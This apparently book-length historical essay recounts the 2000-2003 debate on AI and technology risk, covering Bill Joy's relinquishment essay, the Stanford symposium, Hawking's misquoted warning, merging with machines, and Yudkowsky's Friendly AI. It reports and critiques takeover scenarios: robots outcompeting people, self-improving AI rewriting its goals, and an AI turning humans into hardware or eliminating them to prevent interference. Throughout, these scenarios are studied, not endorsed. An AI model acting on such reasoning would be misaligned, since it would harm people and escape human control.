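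The essay never lists what scientists should stop doing. Joy wrote that humanity would have to agree on where it was going before it could understand what to relinquish. Such a list is easier to imagine for germs than for AI, since a laboratory working on factory robots and one working on our successors might use the same computers and many of the same programs. Joy's own work was an example. He was still improving software, though he said he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine that day coming.

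### Moravec's children

Much of what frightened Joy about robots came from Hans Moravec, who did not share his fear. In a 1995 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec described four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. The first would have the processing power of a reptile, and after about fifty years the robots would surpass humanity in mind and body. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) expected human-level machines by 2040 and superior ones by 2050. The Futurist (1999) summarised the outcome for people as a long, idyllic retirement in which we might have the status of pets or animals in a nature preserve.

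Joy quoted a grimmer passage from the same book. When a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Without intending to kill anyone, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and bid up their prices until people couldn't afford to live. Governments could tax the robot industries to keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while, but Joy understood Moravec to mean that robots would eventually succeed us.

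Moravec was cheerful about this because he regarded the machines as "children of our minds". An unsigned message to the Extropians list in March 2000 explained the idea to people who had just heard about Joy's essay. The writer argued that it is no more tragic for our mind children to succeed us than for our biological children to do so. We don't fight our biological children to stop them "shoving us off the earth prematurely", and the urge to fight the machines sounded to the writer like mindless genetic programming.

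The argument is weaker than it sounds. Children usually inherit the world because their parents grow old, and most parents would object to being killed sooner. If we should discount our fear of being replaced because it comes from our genes, we should also discount our love for our children, which has the same origin and which the comparison relies on. Moravec also assumed that the machines would "share our goals and values". The northern mammals had no such connection with the marsupials they replaced. Someone who doesn't care what comes after us can accept succession on any terms, but the comparison with children works only if the machines inherit something from us, and someone would have to make sure that they did.

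### An afternoon at Stanford

Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec met in public on 1 April 2000, while the essay was still news, at a Stanford symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised it. Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, passed on the announcement with a warning from Foresight's Christine Peterson that things might get a bit heated. The fourth main speaker was John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions to problems by selection. The panelists were Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher close to Foresight, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, who had extended Holland's approach to evolving whole programs. Between 700 and 800 people came, according to Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*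 (2000).

Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel. Mike Linksvayer, who reported on the afternoon for the Extropians list, wrote that Hofstadter had invited nobody who thinks intelligence requires a biological brain. This left out one side of the argument in the hotel bar. csy, in *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, also found no serious naysayers on the panel. The speakers therefore assumed that intelligent machines were possible, and argued about when they would come and what to do about them.

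Kurzweil and Moravec expected rapid progress, while Holland and Koza expected slow progress. Koza tried to measure the difficulty. Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), which includes notes by Craig Kaplan, gives Koza's figures of about 10¹² connections in a brain, each performing about a thousand operations per second, for a total of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Koza's evolved programs had started to rival human results only after one to three "brain-seconds" of computing, and by Linksvayer's account a single brain-second took months on standard PCs. Kurzweil made the good point in reply that a program has to learn a skill only once, and then anyone can copy it.

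Holland objected that faster chips don't make better software. He thought that forecasts thirty years ahead always fail unless a strong theory supports them, and that there was no such theory of intelligence. Davies, a *Wired* reader, made a similar point about Joy's essay in *Letters to the Editor*, writing that much advanced AI research did not need the full power of the computers of the day and that the bottleneck was our understanding of intelligence. This objection was serious because Joy had derived his date of 2030 almost entirely from computing power. Holland gave the board game Go as an example of a problem that would stay hard despite faster chips. Sixteen years later, a program beat one of the world's best Go players.

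The other debate was about relinquishment. Koza expected machine intelligence to come slowly but still supported Joy. Merkle and Moravec opposed Joy, and Kurzweil mostly sided with them. Linksvayer remembered Joy telling the audience that he put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Joy's case rested mainly on pathogens that crazy people would make in their basements, a danger he stressed even more in the talk than in the essay. Merkle argued that people who give up research don't know what they are talking about, that bad people will get the technology anyway, and that it can save lives. He wanted to know whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders, and thought the only way to find out was to do more research.

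Joy then asked Merkle whether biological weapons favoured offence or defence, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. Governments had studied those weapons for decades. If all that research hadn't told Merkle the answer, it was optimistic to expect research on nanotechnology to settle the matter before someone built the weapon. The audience more or less sided with Merkle. According to a comment below csy's account, about half raised their hands for the view that nanotechnology favours offence, a third for defence, and more than two thirds for more study to find out. Those shares add up to about 150%, so many people must have voted both for an answer and for more study.

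Kelly's answer to the day's question was "no way". In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, the written version of his talk, he argued that new species rarely replace old ones. They find new niches, and most extinctions have other causes, such as comets and changes of climate. This contradicts Moravec's story about the marsupials. But Moravec had already pointed out that humans have displaced countless species, and a machine that can do everything we can is more like a human than like a typical new species. Kelly also liked the comparison with children, but he drew a different lesson from it. Parents worry about teenagers and try to give them good values before letting them go, so he thought we should train robots to be good citizens.

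Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware because it might harm the world. Everyone laughed except Joy. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that going ahead at full speed with everything was probably naive. Holland had already suggested a middle course of setting up bodies to regulate and discuss the technology, as people had done with the atomic bomb, and above all avoiding mistakes nobody could recover from.

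### Would a ban drive the work underground?

In *Promise and Peril*, published that October, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's diagnosis. He said he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, comes from thousands of separate projects that keep making things smaller, so there is no single programme to cancel. He argued that if governments banned it, the work would continue underground and terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise.

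He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, which means giving up particular dangerous designs but keeping the field. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can replicate in the natural environment. They could also use Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that cutting off the server stops the copying. When Merkle brought this up at Stanford, Linksvayer had noticed that a machine that obeys broadcast instructions can also receive bad ones.

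Kurzweil was right about who would ignore a ban and continue underground, but he exaggerated how well they would do. He attributed progress to many open, profitable projects, and outlaws would have to work without most of them. A ban that delayed a dangerous invention by twenty years would have some value even if some people evaded it.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People once feared that viruses would destroy the networks, but the damage they did was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. Average damage is the wrong measure for lethal threats, though. If people release a thousand lethal replicators and our defences have a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is only about 37 percent. Defences against computer viruses improve because we survive the infections and learn from them. Kurzweil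 answered that the response to a lethal threat would be far more intense, which is probably true but helps only if there is time to respond.

All his examples of fine-grained relinquishment are about physical replicators. He asks whether we can count on intelligent robots to stay friendly, but he proposes no rule for them. It isn't obvious what such a rule would be. Merkle's replicator is safe because it cannot act without instructions, but people want an intelligent machine so that they don't have to give it instructions for everything.

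Max More had replied for the Extropians in May, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He was much ruder than Kurzweil. He accused Joy of not having done the reading, but he himself wrongly said that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had prompted Joy's worries, when it was between Kurzweil and Searle. He also complained that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's idea of merging with the machines, but Joy does discuss it and rejects it.

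More's first objection was that relinquishment can't work, because six billion people would never agree to it and the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He also argued that if only responsible people gave up the new technologies, they would be disarming themselves, so open societies should develop them faster. The nuclear example is weaker than More thought, since fewer than ten countries had the bomb fifty-five years after Hiroshima. His disarmament argument is strong for weapons, because a weapon protects whoever holds it, but it doesn't apply to what he called "runaway independent superintelligent AI". If nobody can control such a machine, the country that builds it first only makes the accident happen sooner.

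More partly recognized this. He considered runaway AI and nanotechnology far more dangerous than genetic engineering, and granted that AI had received less attention than nanotechnology. He called for more thought about how to limit AI and for preventive measures against "rogue AIs", but didn't say what those measures might be. He preferred that people absorb the technology into themselves.

More also thought relinquishment was wrong. Billions of people were suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and everyone was dying of old age, which he called the "serial extinction" of humanity. Delay would do real harm, which can be roughly compared with its benefit. About 50 million people died each year around 2000, so a ten-year delay in abolishing death would mean 500 million deaths, or about 8 percent of the six billion people then alive. Counting only those people, the delay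 would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. This calculation is not More's, and it favors him by assuming that the technology could end all deaths. Joy, who put the risk at 30 to 50 percent, could reasonably accept such a delay, but More could not, because he thought a global ban had practically no chance of succeeding.

Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether a ban could work. But More added that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved our odds of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate. A person can reasonably take that view of his own life, but it is a strange thing to decide for six billion others.

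### The brakes Joy left out

Joy had written that we were entering the new century "with no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and his colleague Paul Duguid replied within weeks that he had looked for the brakes in the wrong place. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had expected a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Both had extrapolated from the technology alone. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours then slowed nuclear power to a crawl. In a longer version of the argument, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) add that experts in 1974 had predicted 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, when the actual figure was around 100.

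Genetically modified crops were their more recent case. In the late 1990s the industry had looked unstoppable, but within a year or so it faced boycotts, lawsuits and angry farmers. One company had earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, and contamination from the corn was costing it hundreds of millions. So commercial development can also make GNR easier to control, because companies have customers to lose, although Joy saw it as a reason nobody could control GNR. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, agreed that there were brakes on new technology, but said he more often wondered where the gas pedals were.

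Brown and Duguid's reply is the most useful of the early ones because they ask which institutions work, rather than choosing between banning everything and letting everything happen. Their argument weakens Joy's reasons for despair but leaves his proposal mostly intact, since inspections, treaties and professional oaths are social institutions too. They also suggested that warnings like his help prevent the outcomes they predict.

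Their cases are less reassuring about how quickly society can stop a technology. Some of the forces that stopped nuclear power grew stronger after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and society could learn from those accidents because it survived them. Nuclear plants are also large and take years to build, so neighbours have time to object. A boycott could not stop a lone person with a dangerous germ, because he has no customers. A machine that improved itself in a few weeks would not leave time for a public inquiry.

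On robots, Brown and Duguid made a different argument, that the machines were too limited to be a threat. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning, language, common sense or social skills. Robots would not threaten society at least until they could do things like enter a debate or get through a committee meeting. This was a fair description in 2000, but recent chatbots have made it outdated, at least for language. Once machines can debate competently, the case for calm has to rest on the institutions alone.

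### "Confronting Singularity"

Joy's essay was also on the agenda when Foresight's supporters met in Palo Alto from 19 to 21 May 2000. The programme, Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), was titled "Confronting Singularity" and listed relinquishment among the policies to debate. It named Joy as a tentative speaker for a session on trust, where participants would discuss whether people who debug a human-level AI should take a Hippocratic oath. Foresight had been drafting safety guidelines for nanotechnology since early 1999, and its experts were still debating whether to publish them widely when the essay appeared. They now planned to put the guidelines on the web for open review.

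Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who later started an AI company of his own, was to lead a session on runaway AI. He asked participants to assume that human-level AI was possible and would probably arrive in five to thirty years, by design or by accident. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Such an AI could set off Good's intelligence explosion by redesigning itself, and could also rewrite its main goals.
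2. We could hardly contain or outwit it, because it could act directly or persuade people to act for it.
3. What matters is therefore what it will want, and whether we can predict or guide that.

Voss thought the best approach was to put ourselves in the AI's position and work out what values a rational machine would adopt. This is a more precise account of the danger than anything in Joy's essay, since it doesn't depend on terrorists or a swarm of replicators. Its weak point is the idea that reason alone would lead a machine to particular values. If it wouldn't, the machine's goals would depend on what its builders had put in, and we would learn nothing about them by reasoning about its position.

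Josh Hall, who led a session on machine ethics, observed that corporations hire the finest minds available to get around the tax laws, and said it would be silly to expect a superintelligent machine to treat rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics any differently. He wanted machines that would *want* to do the right thing, but admitted that philosophers couldn't agree on what the right thing was. Nick Bostrom's session was to cover whether a self-improving AI would run away to superintelligence or meet diminishing returns. Another participant, Toth-Fejel (2000), dated his reply to Joy, *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, to the second day of the meeting. In it he guessed that humanity would muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes".

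### Why the Extropians were disappointed

Many Extropians had resented Joy from the start. Before reading Joy's essay, Fehlinger (2000) asked in the heading of *Bill Joy* whether Joy was an enemy of the Singularity. He also complained about press reports comparing Joy to Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939. Fehlinger suspected, correctly, that Joy had only just become aware of possibilities that the Extropians' list had been discussing for years.

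The futurists expected *Wired*'s readers to agree with them. The July issue printed replies from 85 people, and the unsigned *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) reported with disappointment that most were favourable to Joy. In Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), two Nobel laureates, Harold Kroto and Mel Schwartz, shared Joy's concern, and his chief executive suggested that people should spend more time on the issues he had raised. The editors had picked the letters and were proud of the essay, so the letters can't be treated as a poll of readers. Many of the writers praised Joy for speaking up but did not say they wanted to give up any research.

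Among the critics on the letters page, Gregory Stock of UCLA thought that nobody would agree to forgo advanced technology without a disaster first, and that only a worldwide totalitarian system could seriously delay it. Michael Lyons, a corporate lawyer, replied in effect to Moravec. If a virus killed everyone tomorrow, he wrote, biological evolution would continue but the "evolution" of computers would stop, so computer development is still something people do and can decide about. In his letter, which the unsigned message quotes, Vinge welcomed Kurzweil's fine-grained approach but warned against bans that can be enforced only with the technology they forbid.

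In a message to the Extropians list on 14 June 2000, Hal Finney criticized Joy's essay for lumping together three technologies that go wrong in different ways. With nanotechnology, he mainly feared misuse. He argued that most nanomachines wouldn't replicate, because this would make them bulky and slow. With biotechnology, he feared accidents, because living things copy themselves and a mistake can spread. He thought biological weapons were probably an even greater danger, though not a new one. With AI, he saw the problem as "the subtle challenge" of living in a world where people may not be the most intelligent beings, especially while the technology was still immature, rather than as one of replication or misuse.

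If Finney was right, remedies for one technology don't work for another. Inspecting laboratories may prevent an escaped germ, and a central server may stop a replicator, but neither protects against a machine that works exactly as its owners hoped and is cleverer than they are. Finney went slightly too far, because software is easier to copy than any germ, and an elite could certainly misuse an obedient superintelligence. But the danger he described would remain even if nobody copied or misused the software. He called this danger "subtle", an odd word for something that might end in extinction, and didn't say what to do about it.

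Finney quoted a remark by Brian Atkins, who was about to found the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky. Atkins hoped the debate would get round to whether *accelerating* the Singularity might be an alternative to relinquishment. He wondered whether reaching superintelligence sooner might avoid the possible dangers that made Joy want to slow down.

In February 2001, after another member of the list suggested that Joy was off his rocker for writing about "the further perfection of extreme evil", Yudkowsky defended the phrase. He wrote that Joy was perfectly right, because evil advances along with technology, and that the threats in the essay were all "more or less real". He objected only to Joy's remedies, which he considered unworkable and a sign of permanent future shock. If aliens landed, he wrote, Joy would scream and run in circles, while the Men in Black of the film would ask the aliens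 for their passports. Yudkowsky said he tried to cultivate the second attitude. His message doesn't explain why he thought relinquishment wouldn't work, perhaps because hardly anyone on the list needed persuading. Later that year he published his own remedy, a design for an AI with benevolent goals.

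## What did Stephen Hawking warn of in 2001, and would merging with machines have helped?

In September 2001 Stephen Hawking, then probably the best-known living physicist, warned that computers might develop intelligence and take over. He urgently wanted a direct connection between computers and the brain, but many newspaper readers thought he wanted to alter human DNA to keep computers from taking over. The correction came out two weeks later, when far fewer people were paying attention.

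Hawking gave an interview to the German news magazine *Focus*, which printed it in its Monday edition with an introduction to his forthcoming book *The Universe in a Nutshell*, IT World Canada reported. *Focus* released the text two days early, on Saturday 1 September, and the English-language press translated his answers back from German. The Associated Press' *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) opened by reporting that people hoping to compete with AI would have to improve themselves through genetic engineering. The next day's Observer carried Paton Walsh's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001). Carrell's *Hawking* (2001), in the Independent, mentioned wiring computers to the brain only as an alternative to engineered humans. When the story reached the New Zealand Herald, Jeremy Rees wrote of a "Terminator-style future" that we could escape by adopting genetic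 modification.

Paton Walsh also reported Hawking as saying that computers double their performance every month, while other reports gave the period as 18 months. Doubling every month would make a computer about 10⁶⁵ times as powerful in 18 years, which is so implausible that the figure should have been checked.

Amara Angelica of KurzweilAI.net, Ray Kurzweil's website, checked the story. Her site had run it too, so she asked Hawking for his original English words and sent them to the Extropians list on 14 September. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) reports that he said genetic engineering would let us increase the complexity of our DNA and improve the human race, but slowly, because each change takes about 18 years to show its effect, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger" that computers would become intelligent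 and take control. He said, "We urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain", so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

In this version, Hawking describes genetic engineering as slow by comparison. The translated version has an extra sentence, in which he says we should follow the genetic road "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones". That sentence matches nothing in the words he supplied, and it turns a remark about slowness into a recommendation. He probably mentioned genes because *Focus* had asked him whether superior robots or a genetically engineered super race was more likely to succeed mankind.

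Angelica blamed the double translation, but the newspapers deserve some of the blame. Even in the translated version, Hawking wanted the brain connection "as quickly as possible" and said the genetic route would be long, yet reporters put the genes in the headlines. The extra sentence was also not completely foreign to his views. In *Science in the Next Millennium*, a 1998 lecture at the White House, he had said that humans need to become more complex if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones. He also said that he was not advocating human genetic engineering, only predicting that somebody would do it.

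### Twelve doublings in one childhood

Hawking's two figures are easy to combine. Eighteen years is twelve periods of 18 months, so while one generation of altered children grows up, computers double twelve times and become 2¹² = 4,096 times as powerful. By the time a second generation has grown up, the factor is about 17 million. The geneticists also learn very slowly. One who starts at 30 sees the result of the first attempt at 48 and of the second at 66, and then retires. (He repeated the comparison almost word for word in 2014, in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*.)

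But making computers 4,096 times as powerful doesn't make them 4,096 times as intelligent. If a calculation takes a year, the faster machine finishes it in a little over two hours and gets the same answer. Some problems hardly benefit from that much speed. In a game with 30 legal moves at every turn, a program that examines every possibility could look only two moves further ahead. Running a program faster also wouldn't correct its errors in interpreting a sentence.

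In his 1998 lecture, Hawking said that computers were fast but showed no sign of intelligence, being less complex than an earthworm's brain, and that the doubling could not go on forever. In Mumbai in January 2001 he gave the speed of light and the atomic nature of matter as the reasons, according to a Times of India report reprinted in GM Watch's *Hawking wants GM humans / "The dead are the lucky ones* (2001). But he expected the doubling to last long enough for computers to become about as complex as the human brain. He argued that if complicated molecules can make people intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make computers intelligent, and that intelligent computers could presumably design better ones.

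This is a good argument that intelligent machines are possible, but it is much weaker evidence of when they will arrive. A brain's worth of transistors connected at random would be very complicated but useless, so somebody has to find the right arrangement. John Holland had made much the same objection at Stanford the year before. On the Extropians list, James Rogers wrote, in a message quoted by another member, that he knew of no operating system that supported general massive parallelism, which is how brains work.

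The doubling is more informative about what happens after someone finds the arrangement. Twelve more doublings would let a program with human abilities do a year's thinking in about two hours, even if nobody had any new ideas. So if the hardware keeps improving, machines that match us will soon surpass us, and Hawking was right to worry about that even though he couldn't predict from his figures when it would happen.

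### Kurzweil's couple of decades

Kurzweil replied within days, having seen only the misreported version. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, dated 5 September, Kurzweil (2001) accepted the danger of falling behind and explained how fast hardware would become intelligent, which the comparison had left out. He expected researchers to finish reverse-engineering the brain within thirty years, which would provide the intelligent software. Machines would then combine human pattern recognition with their own speed, accurate memory and ability to share knowledge instantly.

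He thought the genetic remedy was hopeless. Engineering people before birth would be "absurdly slow" because machines beyond human level would arrive before the first such children grew up. Children engineered in 2001 would have grown up by 2019, well before 2031, but nobody in 2001 knew how to engineer them. His deeper objection also applies to gene therapy for adults. A brain built by DNA computes with electrochemical signals, and by his estimate electronics was already 100 million times faster, so no change to the genes would close the gap.

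Kurzweil also argued that the human genome, with its repetitions removed, contains only about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word. I don't think this argument is very strong, so his case depends on the one about speed. He says himself that the genome specifies processes that grow a brain millions of times more complex than the genome, so a small edit might have large effects.

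But he called merging with the machines "reasonable, desirable and inevitable". He wanted to send microscopic robots called nanobots into the brain without surgery. They would communicate wirelessly with neurons, each other and the web. Surgeons can reach only a few places in the brain, but nanobots could spread through all of it. They would add many trillions of connections to the brain's existing hundred trillion or so.

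He then conceded that even people enhanced in this way would keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades, until around the middle of the century. He cited Hans Moravec's argument that the hybrid brain would eventually be "99.999…% nonbiological" and the biological portion would become "pretty trivial".

Kurzweil gave no calculation, but one is easy to reconstruct. If a person's thinking capacity starts half biological and half electronic, and the electronic half doubles every 18 months while the biological half stays the same, the electronic share is 94 percent after six years, 99.9 percent after fifteen, and 99.999 percent after about twenty-five. The estimate of a couple of decades is therefore roughly right.

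### What would the other 99.999 percent want?

Merging with machines appeals partly as a way around Norbert Wiener's problem of telling a machine what we want. This seems to work with a modest implant, which helps a person get what he wants while his wants remain his own. But if the mind is 99.999 percent machine, the human part, one part in 100,000, has to make its purposes clear to all the rest, and Wiener's problem returns within a single mind.

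Hawking's phrasing obscured this difficulty. He hoped that a direct connection would make computers add to human intelligence instead of opposing it, but a connection only carries signals. If the machine pursues something its owner doesn't want, a faster connection between them may make matters worse.

Requiring the biological part to approve every decision would keep a person in charge, but it would slow the hybrid down. By Amdahl's law in computer engineering, if one percent of the work has to happen at the speed of neurons, the whole mind can run at most 100 times as fast as a person, however fast the electronics are. A pure machine with Kurzweil's 100-million-fold speed advantage has no such limit, so people competing with it would be tempted to consult their biological part less and less often.

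The strongest argument for merging is that it would happen gradually. In the early years, people could notice when an implant influenced them in ways they disliked, and could have it changed while they still understood it. Perhaps the electronic part would also learn its owner's values, as a child learns values from a parent. But nobody in 2001 could say how that would work, and someone would have to design the electronic part to learn the right things. Eliezer Yudkowsky had set himself nearly the same task for a machine separate from any person.

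Kurzweil answered such worries by saying that all machine intelligence derives from human intelligence, because people design the technology. That's true, but people would also design Wiener's bottle factory. He disagreed with Hawking's view that "strong AI", meaning machines with the full range of human intelligence, was a fate to avoid. He thought we could give it values like ours, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". So his answer also required machines with the right values, and the difficult part was agreeing on those values.

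Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, had been more confident a year earlier. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) predicted that robots would never take over from us, because by then there would be no unmodified people to take over from, and the "robot-people" would stay a step ahead of the pure robots. He had good evidence that people accept machines in their bodies. Thousands of deaf people already heard through cochlear implants connected to their nerves, trials of retina chips had begun, and a colleague who had lost both legs had walked on prototype robotic ones. But these devices restored abilities that people had lost and did not make anyone cleverer. Brooks also did not explain why the hybrids would stay ahead, when a builder of pure robots could use the same electronics without first testing them on patients.

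Merging with machines would have given people more time, about twenty years by its leading advocate's own estimate. That would have been useful, but someone would still have had to work out what goals the electronic part should have.

### "Useless hypotheses"

On 2 September, J. R. Molloy wrote of Hawking on the Extropians list, "Another great brain succumbs to the myth of the monstrous machine". A member who posted as Zero Powers defended Hawking, whom he understood to be proposing a symbiosis with machines. He noted that brains have advantages, such as the redundancy that can keep a person going after a stroke, but he expected computers to acquire these too. He thought the biological brain would then only slow people down, and they would do better to abandon it.

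Molloy ended his messages with a list of "useless hypotheses", which included consciousness, free will and the ego. After reading the end of Kurzweil's reply, he added "human values". He argued that these values come from biases that evolved because they helped our genes spread, and that they get in the way of solving problems. A calculator, for example, has no values and is never wrong about arithmetic. He concluded that an AI shaped to fit human values would be weaker.

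Mike Lorrey answered that whether a machine has something like trust or empathy doesn't affect its strength, but does determine whether humanity will see it as malignant or benign. The philosopher and critic Russell Blackford asked Molloy why prizing the ability to solve problems was not itself a value judgment. Blackford also asked what would motivate a mind with no values to solve anything, and recalled David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions.

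Molloy replied on 10 September that an AI has no intrinsic motivation and does nothing if left alone, so he found Hawking's idea of machines opposing people "preposterous". He considered both Kurzweil's appeal to human values and Yudkowsky's Friendly AI remedies for a danger that didn't exist. Arthur Samuel had told Wiener something similar in 1960. Wiener's bottle factory is a counterexample to both arguments, since somebody will give the idle machine a task.

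On 14 September, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Molloy read Hawking's corrected words and objected that adding to human intelligence would strengthen the kind of mind that had planned the attacks. This was a fair objection to merging, since a brain implant works for a fanatic as well as for anyone else. But Molloy then wrote that religion has infected human intelligence and that machine intelligence therefore "opposes human intelligence for good reason", though four days earlier he had thought such opposition preposterous. He now wanted a "pure intelligence" with transhuman values instead of human ones.

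Samantha Atkins called this a faith-based claim, because nobody knew how benevolent or malevolent computer minds would be. Anders Sandberg asked what transhuman values were, and Molloy named rationalism, pure intelligence, the quest for knowledge and the Extropian principles. Sandberg (2001) wondered in *Transhuman Values* why these weren't already human values. He considered pure intelligence a contradiction, because a mind that acts in the real world needs a way to select what matters, and emotion does this for us.

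Robert Bradbury went furthest in separating intelligence from morality. He argued that intelligence is about how much information one can manipulate, while a moral system is about the value one places on that information. He gave the example of a devout Christian he knew who had perfect grades in physics at MIT and was cleverer than he was. He added that even a civilisation with enormous computers would eventually run out of storage and have to decide what to save and what to erase, which intelligence alone doesn't settle. Bradbury was writing about people, but if he was right, we can't expect a machine, or the electronic part of a merged mind, to acquire good values just by becoming more intelligent.

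Yudkowsky, whose institute had chosen to work on AI rather than on enhancing people, stayed out of most of this. When Samantha Atkins complained later that month that Molloy's list of useless hypotheses would put the public off, Yudkowsky objected that she first had to show Molloy was wrong, but he didn't say whether he himself thought Molloy was wrong.

### Martin Rees's even odds

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a warning in 2003 that had much less about machines than Hawking's. He put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive the century, in a passage quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *End of the world?*. His book was called *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in America. He explained in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought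 it unlikely that everyone would die.

Rees listed superintelligent computers among the hazards, but he was much more worried about biology. No chapter title in Rees (2003), *Our final hour*, mentions computers or AI. "Bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed him most, according to Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, and he had bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. In his summary of the case, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) wrote about engineered viruses and embittered loners, much as Bill Joy had, but left out a machine takeover. Campbell (2003), in *Our Final Century*, found "rather dubious comfort" in Rees's book, because if the nearer disasters happened, technology would never get far enough for supercomputers to take us over.

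Rees told Vision that information technology was benign because it improves people's lives without using up more raw materials. He also thought electronic implants that might improve the brain could exist within fifty years, and he counted them among the things that made the century harder to predict.

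## How was Friendly AI meant to work, and what did its critics say?

Bill Joy wanted people to avoid building machines that would need good values, and Ray Kurzweil hoped that people could agree on what those values were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was twenty-one, tried to design such a machine. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the Singularity Institute published on 15 June, describes the design in about 280 pages. Ben Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that can make plans in the real world and whose actions help people and don't harm them, however intelligent it later becomes.

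He planned for bad luck. He pointed out that someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. So he assumed a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, a machine with its own nanotechnology, and nobody able to shut it down. He also assumed that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes, and much of the design is meant to survive them.

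One of the disaster scenarios he discussed came from Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system, including the people, into computing hardware.

### At the microphone

Minsky and Yudkowsky had argued briefly about this example at a Foresight meeting in Palo Alto in September 2000. The programme, Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000), lists Yudkowsky on the Sunday afternoon with a plan for making machine intelligence happen sooner, followed immediately by Minsky, who is marked "probable".

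*Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives Yudkowsky's account of what happened next, though Minsky may have remembered it differently. Minsky raised the Riemann example during his talk. In the discussion period, Yudkowsky began to answer that under most definitions of Friendliness this would be a case of a subgoal overriding a supergoal. Minsky interrupted to say he didn't believe anyone could give a real definition of Friendliness, and Yudkowsky said he would come to that in a minute. Minsky then said, "Get this person away from the microphone", and Christine Peterson of Foresight appeared at Yudkowsky's side and asked him to come away. Yudkowsky wrote this down five months later because rumours of a heated row were affecting whether anyone wanted him as a speaker. He said that his whole contribution to the row had been the word "What?" and that he had felt deeply hurt.

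Yudkowsky described the example differently in an earlier message to the Extropians list, in October 2000. In that version, Minsky's machine was working on the Goldbach conjecture, another old problem about primes, and might wipe us out to stop us from interfering, rather than to use us as raw material. Yudkowsky didn't think much of either version. He wrote that Minsky hadn't got very far, and that he had written Minsky off unless something new came up.

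### No instinct to hit back

Yudkowsky thought that people who feared AI often imagined it resenting its makers because they were attributing human nature to a machine that had no reason to share it. When a person is punched in the nose, his adrenaline flows and his hands form fists before he has thought about it, because hitting back discouraged further punches among our ancestors. Evolution took a very long time to build this reflex, and Yudkowsky argued that nothing so complicated would appear in source code by accident. A young AI that was punched might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time, or it might ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself occasionally.

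He granted that a machine could conclude that retaliation is sometimes useful, but it could drop that conclusion whenever retaliation stopped helping. People need a reflex because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, which leaves little time for reasoning in a fight. A processor that runs two billion steps a second has time to work out the reasons again every time, so it gains almost nothing from having an instinct to retaliate.

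He also attributed human selfishness to evolution. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so our goals centre on ourselves. Intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine self-centred goals, and he imagined that a young Friendly AI asked about its own welfare would answer, "The welfare of what?" A designer could, however, add such goals.

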